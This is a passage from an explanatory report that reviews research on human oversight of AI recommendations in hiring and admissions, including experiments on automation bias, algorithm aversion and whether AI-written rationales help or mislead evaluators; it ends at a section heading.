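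In the model, each applicant is either good or bad, and a tool gives the recruiter a score between 0 and 1. The recruiter uses the score to work out the probability that the applicant is good. She can accept the more likely answer, or she can check, which takes effort *C* and tells her for certain. A correct decision is worth 1 to her. Checking gives her 1 − *C*, so it is worthwhile only if the probability lies between *C* and 1 − *C*. A more precise tool pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1, so fewer applicants fall in that range.

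The table works this out from Dell'Acqua's formulas for an invented case in which half the applicants are good and *C* is 0.1.

| Accuracy of the tool alone | Applicants the recruiter checks | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 75% | 80% | 1.0% |
| 87.5% | 41% | 1.6% |
| 97% | 10% | 0.7% |

When the tool improves from 75% to 87.5%, the recruiter makes more wrong decisions because they check only half as many applicants. The increase is small here but grows when checking is harder. If *C* is 0.3, a recruiter with the 75% tool checks 40% of applicants and gets 9% of decisions wrong.

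The recruiter is behaving sensibly. If mistakes and effort both count as losses, the total loss falls steadily as the tool improves. The employer may still be worse off, because it suffers from the mistakes while the recruiter makes the effort.

Dell'Acqua assumes that checking always reveals the truth, and acknowledges that this is unrealistic. The assumption does not hold when selectors judge values, because rereading an application cannot tell them for certain whether the applicant is compassionate. It also leads to the model's result that algorithm aversion never makes decisions worse, since a recruiter who underrates the tool checks more often and always finds the right answer. But if checking is fallible and her own reading is right 70% of the time, she can make decisions worse by trusting it over a recommendation that is 90% likely to be correct. The model fits factual checks better,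 such as whether an applicant wrote the sentence that a tool quotes. Dell'Acqua went on to test the model's predictions in an experiment with 181 recruiters.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, found that paying people to check a tool's output becomes more expensive as the tool improves. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox, according to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative. An invented example shows how it can arise. Checking a file takes effort that a reviewer values at £2, and always catches a mistake. Her employer can't see whether she checked, only whether a mistake got through, so it pays her a bonus for each file where none did. If the tool is wrong on one file in 10, skipping the check gives her a 10% chance of losing the bonus, so the bonus must be at least £20 to make checking worthwhile. If the tool is wrong on one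 file in 100, the bonus must be at least £200, and the employer pays it on every file if she always checks.

An employer facing such costs may reasonably delay buying the tool, accept its occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable one that keeps people alert. Bastani and Cachon's work also suggests that a tool with predictable weaknesses would be a better option. If a university knows that its software handles school leavers well but people returning from long career breaks badly, its reviewers can concentrate on the second group.

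Bonuses for accuracy are also hard to use in selection, because someone has to recognise a mistake and often nobody can. An employer could add files with known errors to the pile and count how many the reviewers catch. This would measure how closely they attend to facts, but not how well they judge values.

### Arguments for a human decision

Even if a tool predicted better than any selector, there would still be reasons for a person to decide. The most basic is that trading off values requires deciding which outcome matters most, and no prediction can settle that.

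This is a good argument for having people choose the outcomes and the weights, but a weaker one for letting them decide each case as they like. If a panel agrees to give compassion a weight of 0.6 and numerical reasoning 0.4, but then decides holistically, the weights its members actually use will drift from one applicant to the next. Applying a formula would match their stated values more closely.

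On the other hand, people often discover what they value only when they meet a hard case. With those weights, an applicant who scores 2 for compassion and 10 for reasoning gets 5.2, while one who scores 5 for both gets 5.0. The panel may then realise that it never wanted anyone with a 2 for compassion. The best response would be to add a minimum score for compassion and apply it to every applicant, including those already considered, because overriding the formula for this one applicant would leave the faulty rule in place for the others.

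A second argument is that someone must answer for the choice. In *Better together?*, a legal analysis of human oversight under the European Union's AI Act, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) point out that courts cannot hold an AI system liable. A system cannot compensate a victim, and the threat of punishment doesn't deter it. If a named person makes the decision, a rejected applicant at least knows whom to hold responsible.

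But a signature only makes someone accountable if they could have decided otherwise. An admissions tutor who has one afternoon to approve 200 recommendations can't reasonably answer for each of them. The head of admissions who bought the tool and set the timetable had more control over the results. The need for accountability is therefore a reason to make someone responsible for the whole process, but it doesn't require a separate human judgement on every file.

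The third argument is that unusual cases need discretion. Corrêa and colleagues describe a teacher who learns that a failing student has a learning disability or is looking after siblings, and offers support or a different form of assessment. A system that applied one standard to everyone would have penalised the student. Values-based selection has many such cases. For example, a school leaver who spent two years caring for her mother may have poor grades because of the experience that suits her to nursing.

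Some defenders of discretion have gone further and claimed that statistics can't apply to individuals. Recht quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport, who argued in 1942 that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it is a fallacy to give a particular delinquent an 80% chance of reoffending, because he either will or won't, for reasons to do with his own life. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill answered this kind of argument about medicine in 1952, pointing out that if every patient is unique, a doctor can't learn from earlier patients either. An experienced interviewer who says she can spot a good nurse is also relying on past cases, even if she hasn't written them down.

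This reply doesn't refute the more modest claim that selectors should be able to act on rare facts. Records of managers overriding job tests can help to show whether selectors use that power well. Because interviewers favour people like themselves, selectors may empathise mainly with applicants who resemble them. A university could reduce this risk by asking every applicant about caring duties and illness, so that help doesn't depend on who mentions them.

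Accuracy may also be the wrong test of discretion. Recht notes that people subject to a decision care more about how it affects them than about the average. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, similarly criticises the debate over humans in the loop for concentrating on whether the recruiter exercises sound judgement and neglecting whether the person judged can understand and question the decision. A selector's power to override doesn't help applicants who can't tell the selector that something is wrong.

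### Arguments against relying on human oversight

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee the algorithms governments use, and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't provide the oversight these policies require, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. Second, the policies legitimise flawed tools as a result, because an agency can answer any complaint by saying that a person makes the final decision, so nobody has to fix the tool or ask whether to use it at all. When something goes wrong, the front-line worker gets the blame, though the vendor and the agency's managers made the choices that caused it.

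The same could easily happen in hiring. A vendor might tell a hospital that its values score is "only advisory", and the hospital might then skip the validation study it would demand for an automatic system.

Defenders of oversight can reply that more time, better training and a clearer display might improve reviewers' performance. A reviewer who catches one mistake in five is also better than none, provided she introduces fewer than she catches. Corrêa and colleagues list overreliance, lack of time and lack of knowledge as objections, but conclude that the extra safeguard still seems preferable from a regulator's point of view.

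Green's proposal can accommodate much of this, because it would keep people in the process. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one and show evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public would then review the case. The disagreement is therefore mainly about what to assume when there is no evidence. Green has the better argument here, because an untested safeguard can do harm if people relax other precautions because of it. The test must also cover the person and the tool together. According to a paper summarised by the European Corporate Governance Institute, rules often require a human decision-maker but then assess the algorithm's predictions as if nobody else were involved.

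Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, object to predictive optimisation as a class. They define it as using machine learning to predict a future outcome for individuals and then basing decisions about them on the prediction. A model that predicts each applicant's first-year grades, so that a college can admit those with the highest predictions, fits the definition. A fixed rule about test scores doesn't, because it involves no machine learning. Nor does a model that imitates admissions officers' past decisions, because it predicts no future outcome.

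They make seven objections to such tools:

- **Predictions are not interventions.** A good forecast of who will struggle on a course doesn't show whom the course would help most.
- **The target is a stand-in.** A company that hires for predicted sales may get people who are rude to customers and colleagues.
- **The training data don't match the applicants.** HireVue, a company that sells hiring assessments, trains its models on people its clients have already hired.
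- **Social outcomes are hard to predict.** Published figures for HireVue imply that its models would rank a good performer above a poor one between 68% and 81% of the time, depending on the industry, when guessing would achieve 50%.
- **Performance differs between groups.** When groups have different average outcomes, no tool can satisfy every reasonable definition of fairness at once.
- **Applicants can't contest the result.** Proper explanations and appeals would use up much of the time that the tool saves.
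- **People adapt.** Applicants fill their CVs with words from the job advertisement.

Wang and colleagues looked for evidence of each problem in eight widely used applications, including HireVue's, and found at least partial evidence in every case. They concluded that predictive optimisation is "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that developers and the organisations that use their tools must show that a tool avoids these problems before deploying it. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they dropped that phrase and wrote that the concerns cause predictive optimisation to "fail on its own terms".

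Many tools for values-based selection fall outside the definition, because software that scores an essay or interview as a trained rater would is imitating human judgement. Wang and colleagues still don't regard such tools as automatically legitimate, since the tools can reproduce the raters' biases. They accept that their criticism applies less strongly when a person uses the prediction as one factor among several. They demand more justification for imposing a burden, such as detention before trial, than for allocating an opportunity, such as a university place. They also allow private firms more latitude, partly because a rejected applicant can usually try another employer, though that reason is weaker if all the employers in a town buy the same tool.

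The main reply is that the tool should be compared with whatever would replace it. Selectors who judge holistically are also trying to predict how applicants will turn out. They too learn mostly from the people they hired, rely on stand-ins for what they care about, and face applicants who adapt. The difficulty of prediction is not in itself a reason to prefer the selector if, as Kuncel and colleagues found, she usually predicts less well than a simple rule. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement is noisy and biased, and that a flawed system might be legitimate if every alternative would cause other serious harm. Their objections apply more clearly to complicated models than to fixed rules. A short list of criteria with published weights is easier to contest, and by their account well-designed formulas of this kind are about as accurate as machine learning on a range of tasks.

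A developer could also meet this burden of proof. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include all four who wrote the earlier paper, treats introducing such a system as an intervention in its own right. On this view, a university should compare what happens to applicants with and without the tool, and a high correlation in past data is not enough.

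Wang and colleagues also suggest a partial lottery, which draws at random from everyone who meets a minimum standard. A nursing course with 80 places might admit 60 applicants who are clearly ahead and draw lots for the other 20 places among 50 whose scores are too close to separate. Selectors would not have to invent reasons to prefer one near-identical applicant to another. A lottery would be a poor choice if the scores did carry useful information about those 50, because it would discard some of that information.

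## Controlled experiments on how far selectors follow a recommendation

Arguments about human oversight depend partly on what selectors do when a tool gives them bad advice. Experimenters can test this by giving randomly assigned groups different advice about similar applicants, so that any difference between the groups' choices comes from the advice or from chance. Two large experiments of this kind seem to contradict each other. In one, people followed a biased tool up to 90% of the time, while in the other, professionals followed a tool only slightly more often than if they had tossed a coin.

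### Choosing among equally qualified candidates

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) analysed the choices of 528 people in the United States recruited through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. Each received $8.65 for about 25 minutes' work, whatever they chose. The experiment covered eight well-paid occupations, such as nurse practitioner and construction manager, and eight poorly paid ones, such as home health aide and housekeeper.

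In each round, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and pick three people to interview. Four candidates were men with similar qualifications, two of them White and two from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The fifth lacked the qualifications and was there to catch participants who weren't reading. ChatGPT wrote the work histories, and for each job the researchers used the four that an earlier group of raters had scored most alike. The candidates' names and their memberships in student and heritage societies signalled their race.

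Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other. Participants had no advice in the first round, but in the next three a simulated AI recommended some of the candidates. Its advice was neutral in one round, moderately biased in another, and extremely biased in another, when it recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The moderate bias either matched the average preference of three real language models or reversed it. The table shows the researchers' statistical estimates of how often White candidates got two of the three places.

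| Advice from the simulated AI | Well-paid jobs | Poorly paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderate bias for the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Only the other group | 9% | 14% |

With no advice or neutral advice, participants treated the groups about equally, and the gap between 41% and 54% could easily be chance. With biased advice, they tended to favour whichever group the AI favoured. The 90% figure applies only to extreme bias in well-paid jobs, but the results for moderate bias are just as worrying. For well-paid jobs, about 74% of the AI's moderately biased recommendations favoured White candidates, and participants favoured them in 75% of rounds.

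The percentages overstate the effect on who gets an interview, because even selectors who fully followed the advice gave one of the three interview places to the other group. If White candidates get two of the three places in 90% of rounds, they get about 63% of all interviews, up from 50% without advice. That is still a big advantage over people with similar qualifications.

Carelessness doesn't fully explain the result. Participants picked the unqualified candidate in 15% of rounds, compared with the 60% expected from picking at random, so most people were reading. The researchers excluded the rounds in which participants picked him. When the AI recommended only non-White candidates for well-paid jobs, even participants who rated its recommendations as poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates than they were without advice.

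Some participants took an implicit association test before screening the résumés, and the rest took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly a person sorts words and pictures when a racial group shares a key with high or low status. Many employers use such tests in bias training. Participants who took it first were about 13 points more likely to favour Black or Hispanic candidates for well-paid jobs. In comparisons involving Asian candidates, the main change was that these participants favoured Asian candidates for poorly paid jobs about 13 points less often.

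This is weak evidence for using the test as a safeguard. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. The estimates also average over rounds with and without advice, so they don't show that the test helped anyone resist the AI. Participants' test scores didn't predict their choices.

### Professionals with money at stake

In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, used real people as applicants. 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, and also decided how much of a loan they would repay. The researchers then recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals. Each chose one person from each of 12 pairs of these applicants, either to hire for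 the adding task or to receive the loan.

The choices involved small amounts of real money. A human resources professional earned 4 points for every correct sum by one of the people she hired, minus a 100-point wage paid to that person. An applicant with the average of 61 correct sums would earn her 144 points, or about €6.20. Bankers received whatever their borrower repaid.

The professionals saw each applicant's gender, age group, nationality, education, income and interview score, which came from a questionnaire about motivation and confidence. About a third decided without a tool. Another third had a "fair" tool that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a tool that used both, strongly favouring men and slightly favouring Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the tool might lead them to discriminate. Both tools graded each characteristic and gave an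 overall grade, from double minus to double plus.

In Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues' *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the professionals mostly relied on their own judgment. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, the largest gap in the experiment, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed the fair tool no more than the discriminatory one. The groups with a tool earned no more than the group without one, even though most professionals would have earned significantly more by always following either tool, a pattern that fits the definition of algorithm aversion.

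The discriminatory tool still changed who got chosen. Without a tool, the professionals favoured women over men with otherwise similar profiles. The fair tool removed this preference, while the discriminatory tool turned it into a preference for men. The discriminatory tool also led the professionals to choose against Italians.

A weak influence can skew hiring if it always favours the same group. Suppose 1,000 selectors each choose between a man and a woman who are equally good, and a tool that always recommends the man makes each selector 5 percentage points more likely to pick him. About 550 men and 450 women would get the jobs. An employer who checked the records would see that selectors had overridden the tool 45% of the time, and might conclude that oversight was working well.

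The researchers also tested whether an accurate tool might help prejudiced selectors to discriminate. For example, a selector might hire a woman only if she seems at least two points better than a male rival. If she is really one point better, an accurate tool shows him this and he rejects her. Without the tool, he might misjudge her lead as three points and hire her. The experiment found no sign of this effect, as the professionals' stated preferences affected their choices about equally with and without a tool.

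### Why the results differ

Differences in the candidates probably explain much of the gap between the two experiments. Wilson and colleagues matched their candidates on quality, so participants could follow the AI without choosing someone who looked worse, and its advice could decide an otherwise even choice. The European professionals compared people who differed in characteristics such as education, income and interview score, which gave them their own reasons to prefer one.

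The advice also differed between the two studies. Wilson and colleagues' participants had about a minute for each qualified résumé, so a recommendation saved them work. The professionals had only six short facts about each applicant and could weigh them in seconds. They saw grades and had to work out whom the tool favoured. Those with the discriminatory tool had also received a warning about it, while Wilson and colleagues told participants only that they were studying whether AI recommendations resembled human ones and saved time.

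Preferences may have played a part too. Before choosing, the professionals had to say which characteristics mattered to them and which type of applicant they favoured, and they then saw their answers in a table. A professional who had just said that education mattered most might well stick to that. Wilson and colleagues did not ask their participants to state preferences, and those participants showed no clear racial preference when they chose without advice.

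Money is a less convincing explanation. Wilson and colleagues' participants received a flat fee, so they had no financial reason to question the AI, whereas the professionals could lose money by choosing badly. But most of the professionals would have earned more by following the tool, so the incentive should have made them follow it more. It could have made them follow it less only if they trusted their own judgement more than the tool.

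Neither experiment varied all these features separately, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Still, many applicants near a cut-off in a competitive round are about equally good, as Wilson and colleagues' candidates were. A tool's bias may therefore have the most effect on choices between these applicants, where selectors also have the least reason to notice it.

### Better tools and less careful recruiters

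Dell'Acqua's model predicts that selectors check less when a tool is more accurate. Neither experiment tested this, but he did in 2022 with 181 freelance recruiters. He paid them their usual hourly rates, which averaged about $40, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview, judging only mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew which decisions were correct.

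Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each recruiter an almost perfect tool, one that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, or no tool. Recruiters with a tool knew roughly how accurate it was. All the recruiters learned whether they had been right on each of the first 12 applications, and only the other 32 counted. The table adds his estimated effects to the averages for recruiters without a tool.

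| Accuracy of the tool | Advice followed | Correct decisions | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | n/a | 72% | 20 seconds |
| About 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| About 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Over 99% | 85% | 85% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the 75% tool spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% tool, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. This supports the prediction that people check less when they trust a tool more. The evidence that recruiters with the 85% tool also made worse decisions is weak. The difference between 74% and 75% correct could easily be due to chance. On a ten-point scale that also took account of recruiters' confidence, those with the 75% tool scored about 0.2 points higher, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

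The weaker tool helped mainly the recruiters with more hiring experience. But the almost perfect tool helped the less experienced recruiters more, raising their accuracy by 17 percentage points, compared with 11 for the more experienced.

In the blog post *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same numbers, which is that the recruiters followed the better tool too little. The tool would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted its advice, and their changes reduced this to 74%.

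A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that, for every 100 applications, recruiters with the 85% tool overrode it about 26 times, correcting about 8 mistakes and making about 18 new ones. The same calculation for the 75% tool implies that they corrected 24 of its 25 mistakes, which is hard to believe, so both counts should be treated with some caution. But accuracy fell from 85% to 74% with the better tool, so most overrides of it must have been wrong.

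Collins also doubts that the tools' accuracy caused the difference between the groups. The instructions said that the better tool had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some", so recruiters may have reacted to the wording rather than the numbers. He suggests repeating the experiment with the descriptions mixed, and expects the effect on time to hold up better than the effect on accuracy. The paper was still unpublished when he wrote, in December 2024. This early result is a reason for employers to monitor how long selectors spend on files, but it doesn't justify buying a worse tool.

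### Results across many experiments

Larger reviews support the finding that people often make a good tool's decisions worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, mostly on older kinds of AI. People with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever did better.

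Much depended on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by an average of 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. One set of experiments shows the pattern well, because the AI was right 73% of the time on two different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
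| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. For example, someone who can barely tell fake reviews from real ones also can't tell when the AI has misjudged one.

The same researchers updated the review for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and read the studies and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. The pattern was much the same as before. People with AI performed 0.53 better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few of the experiments tested the AI by itself. The researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage, though a second AI agent from a different model family checked more. The two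 reviews share almost no studies, which makes their agreement more convincing.

Results were better when people and AI did different parts of a task. The improvement over people working alone was also larger when the AI gave explanations, although the 2024 review had found no clear effect of explanations. Both patterns come from comparing different experiments, so other differences between those experiments could explain them.

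Even if selectors do better with a tool than without one, the tool might do better still on its own, at least for some parts of the job. A fair test therefore needs to compare decisions made by selectors alone, by the tool alone, and by both together.

### When a tool changes what selectors care about

The experiments on accuracy scored decisions as right or wrong. But a tool can also change how people weigh one good quality against another, without misleading them about any applicant. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) tested this with 2,140 Americans recruited online. Participants played officials deciding either whether to release defendants before trial or whether to approve government loans for home improvements. Each decision requires weighing a risk against another goal, such as a defendant's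 liberty or help for people on low incomes.

A risk score could make such decisions harsher by raising the official's estimate of the risk, or by leading the official to give the same estimate more weight. Green and Chen separated these effects by comparing how likely people were to detain a defendant or refuse a loan at the same level of perceived risk, with and without the score.

The score made people's estimates more accurate, but it also changed how much weight they gave to risk. In the loan cases, participants became more cautious at every level of perceived risk, which cut the aid they gave by 8.3%. In the pretrial cases, they reacted more strongly to increases in perceived risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%.

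The same could happen with the two nursing applicants from the first section, of whom A scored higher for compassion and B for numerical reasoning. A selector who gives compassion a weight of 0.6 prefers A. If new software puts a reasoning score at the top of every file and her weight on compassion slips to 0.5, she will prefer B, although her beliefs about both applicants have not changed. To detect this, the university would have to compare the weights implied by selectors' decisions with and without the software, because checking the accuracy of the scores would not reveal it.

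Green and Chen's participants were not officials, and the changes were modest. Some evidence suggests that professionals react to scores in a similar way. In an earlier experiment that Green and Chen describe, 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk assessment made them more likely to jail a poor defendant and less likely to jail a better-off one, though the experiment couldn't show whether their estimates or their priorities had changed. Real caseworkers may respond only to extreme scores. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they considered extreme scores but disregarded middling ones.

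### Invented applicants and short sessions

Nobody's career depended on any of these hiring experiments. Wilson and colleagues used fictional candidates. Dell'Acqua's recruiters thought they were screening for a large client, but the applications came from survey data. The Joint Research Centre's applicants were real, but a person who missed out on the sums job lost only €4.30. In a real round, selectors might check a recommendation more carefully if they must work with the new colleague or defend a rejection on appeal, and less carefully if they have 300 files to get through by Friday. The experiments can't show which effect would be stronger.

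The experiments were also short. The longest sessions lasted about an hour, whereas an admissions tutor might use the same tool for several years. Her trust in it could grow out of habit or collapse after one embarrassing mistake, and her colleagues' opinions would affect it too. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment got immediate feedback on their first 12 decisions, while a tutor might wait years to learn how a student turned out.

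Short sessions are especially bad at testing whether people notice rare mistakes. If a tool makes a serious error in one file in 100, a batch of 44 files has about a 64% chance of containing none. Experimenters therefore use tools that are wrong often or biased in every round, but a selector who catches frequent errors may still miss one that occurs once a month.

None of the hiring experiments involved judging compassion or integrity. Experimenters prefer sums and maths tests because they have right answers. Selectors might rely on a tool more when judging values, because they can't easily check its advice, or less, because they think people are better at such judgements. In follow-up interviews, the Joint Research Centre's professionals were least willing to rely on AI for judging soft qualities, but that doesn't show what they would do with a values score in front of them. Finding out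 would take a trial in a real round, as in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in selective college admissions.

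## Controlled experiments on explanations and overrides

Vaccaro and colleagues' two reviews differed on whether explanations help people work with AI. The evidence is confusing partly because researchers use "explanation" for anything from a bar chart to a short essay, and each kind lets a selector check something different.

### What each kind of explanation lets a selector check

The nursing applicant who scored 8 for compassion and 5 for numerical reasoning has a total of 6.8, using weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If the average applicant scores 6 on both and the cut-off for an interview is 6.5, a tool could explain its recommendation to interview her in at least five ways.

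| Explanation | Example | What the selector can check |
|---|---|---|
| Feature weights | Compassion added 1.2 to the average total of 6.0, and reasoning took away 0.4 | Whether the tool counts the right things in the agreed proportions |
| Written rationale | A paragraph arguing that she has shown lasting concern for other people | Whether the argument makes sense, and any facts it mentions |
| Quoted evidence | Two sentences from her statement about caring for her grandfather | Whether she wrote them and whether they fit the rubric |
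| Counterfactual | With 7 for compassion, she would have missed the cut-off | How much the result depends on one mark |
| Arguments on both sides | The case for interviewing her and the case against | Whether the recommendation ignores a good opposing reason |

The feature weights in the first row are each weight multiplied by the applicant's distance from the average: 0.6 × (8 − 6) = 1.2 and 0.4 × (5 − 6) = −0.4. A complicated model has no fixed weights, so developers must estimate each detail's contribution. One common method, SHAP, adds the applicant's details one at a time in every possible order and averages how far each one moves the score. This might show that a tool lowers scores for gaps in employment, but not whether this applicant deserved her 8.

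A counterfactual shows the selector which marks are worth checking. This applicant would not have got an interview with one mark less for compassion, so a careful selector would reread the evidence for that mark. Purdue's fellowship tool quotes the evidence, which makes rereading quick. Quotes can still mislead by omission, for instance if the software includes the lines about the grandfather but leaves out the next one, in which the applicant says she did it for the inheritance.

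Written rationales are harder to check because a language model can produce a fluent case for almost any decision, and the text may not describe how the model reached its decision. An explanation that satisfies an applicant's legal right to one may not help a selector find mistakes.

People are more likely to use an explanation if it saves them work. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which people could check an AI's reading of a passage by reading it themselves or by studying the AI's summary and explanation. Both were equally hard, and people accepted the AI's answer without doing either. By that standard, it is worth showing a selector two quoted sentences, but probably not a page of argument about a one-page statement.

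Even when people use an AI's explanations, they may not get better at deciding when to override it. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues asked people to judge an AI's guesses about strangers' occupations, based on short biographies in which the words behind each guess were highlighted. According to Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?*, participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the highlighted words concerned gender rather than the job, because they suspected bias. These overrides were no more accurate than the others. A highlighted "she" is a reason to suspect bias, but a selector can't tell from it whether a particular recommendation is wrong.

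*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a better result for parole decisions. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations and the explanations, so they controlled the size and direction of the bias. Developers of real hiring tools have to estimate the bias, and an explanation based on a poor estimate could make decisions less fair.

### Bare recommendations and written rationales at MIT Solve

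The most informative test of written rationales used applications from projects. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) report it in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, and an earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, describes the experiment in detail. The researchers worked with MIT Solve, an organisation that funds and supports social entrepreneurs and has since adopted its own screening tool. In 2024 they drew 48 submissions at random from the 531 entries to a competition on fair access to health care. They recruited 72 staff, judges and other associates of MIT Solve and 156 students as evaluators. These 228 people made 3,002 decisions to pass or fail a project.

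Each evaluator worked in two of three conditions, in random order. The first had no recommendations, the second showed whether GPT-4 recommended passing or failing the project on each of five criteria, and the third added a rationale of about 200 words for each criterion. Everyone could read the full submission and an AI-written summary, so even the condition without recommendations included some help from AI. A countdown gave evaluators two and a half minutes per project, but reading all five rationales at an ordinary pace would take about four.

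Without recommendations, evaluators made the same decision as the AI 54% of the time. Agreement rose to 73% with bare recommendations and 75% with rationales. Lane and colleagues put the overall effect of AI at 19%, meaning percentage points. Nearly all the difference between bare recommendations and those with rationales came from one type of recommendation. Three of MIT Solve's five criteria were factual, such as whether the project had a prototype. Its screeners regarded the other two as matters of opinion: whether the application was complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. The table shows how often evaluators' decisions matched the AI's.

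| AI's recommendation | No recommendation shown | Bare recommendation | With rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on a factual criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Fail on a matter of opinion | 24% | 44% | 56% |

Rationales made no difference when the AI recommended passing a project, and any difference they made when it rejected one on the facts could be due to chance. When the AI rejected a project on a matter of opinion, rationales added 12 points, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. These rejections are the part of the experiment most like judging values, but they cover only 17 projects, so another batch might give a rather different figure. The MIT Solve associates were swayed about as much as the students in these cases.

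The researchers also made the AI strict. They told it to pass only projects that clearly met the criterion, and they set its pass mark so that more than half would fail. It passed 42%, while evaluators without recommendations passed 68%. Some of the disagreement was therefore about how strict to be. A rationale that lists a project's faults can move an evaluator towards the stricter standard without justifying that standard.

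Whether the decisions improved depends on how one defines quality. For the earlier version, Lane and colleagues compared the average ratings that other MIT Solve judges gave to the projects evaluators passed and to those they failed. A larger gap means the evaluators were better at telling strong projects from weak ones. The table gives the gaps implied by the paper's estimates.

| Judges' rating | No recommendation shown | Bare recommendation | With rationale |
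|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the challenge | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Innovativeness | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Feasibility | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Impact | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

By this measure, both kinds of help led to better decisions than no help, and the differences between the two are small compared with the margins of error. The newest version uses a panel of four experts to classify decisions as right or wrong, according to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary by the consultancy Okoone. An abstract published by TECHNIS, a research network, for a talk in November 2026 reports that recommendations alone improved decisions by the new standard, but rationales did not. Evaluators with rationales rejected substantially more projects that the experts would have advanced.

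Rationales did worse than bare recommendations on one of the two measures and no better on the other, so neither result supports adding them. Both measures also rely on experts' opinions, because nobody followed up to see which projects improved anyone's health.

The most worrying result is that evaluators were less likely to correct the AI's mistaken recommendations to reject good projects when they also saw its rationale. In a podcast interview, ESSEC Knowledge's *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, co-author Charles Ayoubi says evaluators overrode these recommendations about 80% of the time when they saw only the recommendation, but 40% of the time when they also saw the rationale. These figures come from a subset of the 28 projects the AI rejected, so a few unusual projects could have shifted them considerably.

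Lane and colleagues suggest that evaluators who engaged more, as measured by mouse clicks, resisted the AI more, but their estimates support a weaker claim. When the AI rejected a project on the facts, evaluators who clicked more were also more likely to reject it, even if they hadn't seen the recommendation. Rationales weakened this link without reversing it (−0.39 + 0.29 = −0.10). Another co-author, Léonard Boussioux, says in the Foster School of Business's *AI in the Driver's Seat?* that experts examined the AI's suggestions more critically but usually ended up agreeing with them and saved no time.

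Applying any of this to people is an inference. A selector might hesitate more before rejecting a person than a project, and she may have an interview as well as a form. But a rationale about someone's character is even harder to check, because she can't look for "lacks genuine warmth" in a document the way an evaluator can look for a prototype in a submission. Rationales seem more likely than not to be at least as persuasive in values-based selection, and an employer should assume so until someone tests it.

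### A confidence figure or the opposing case

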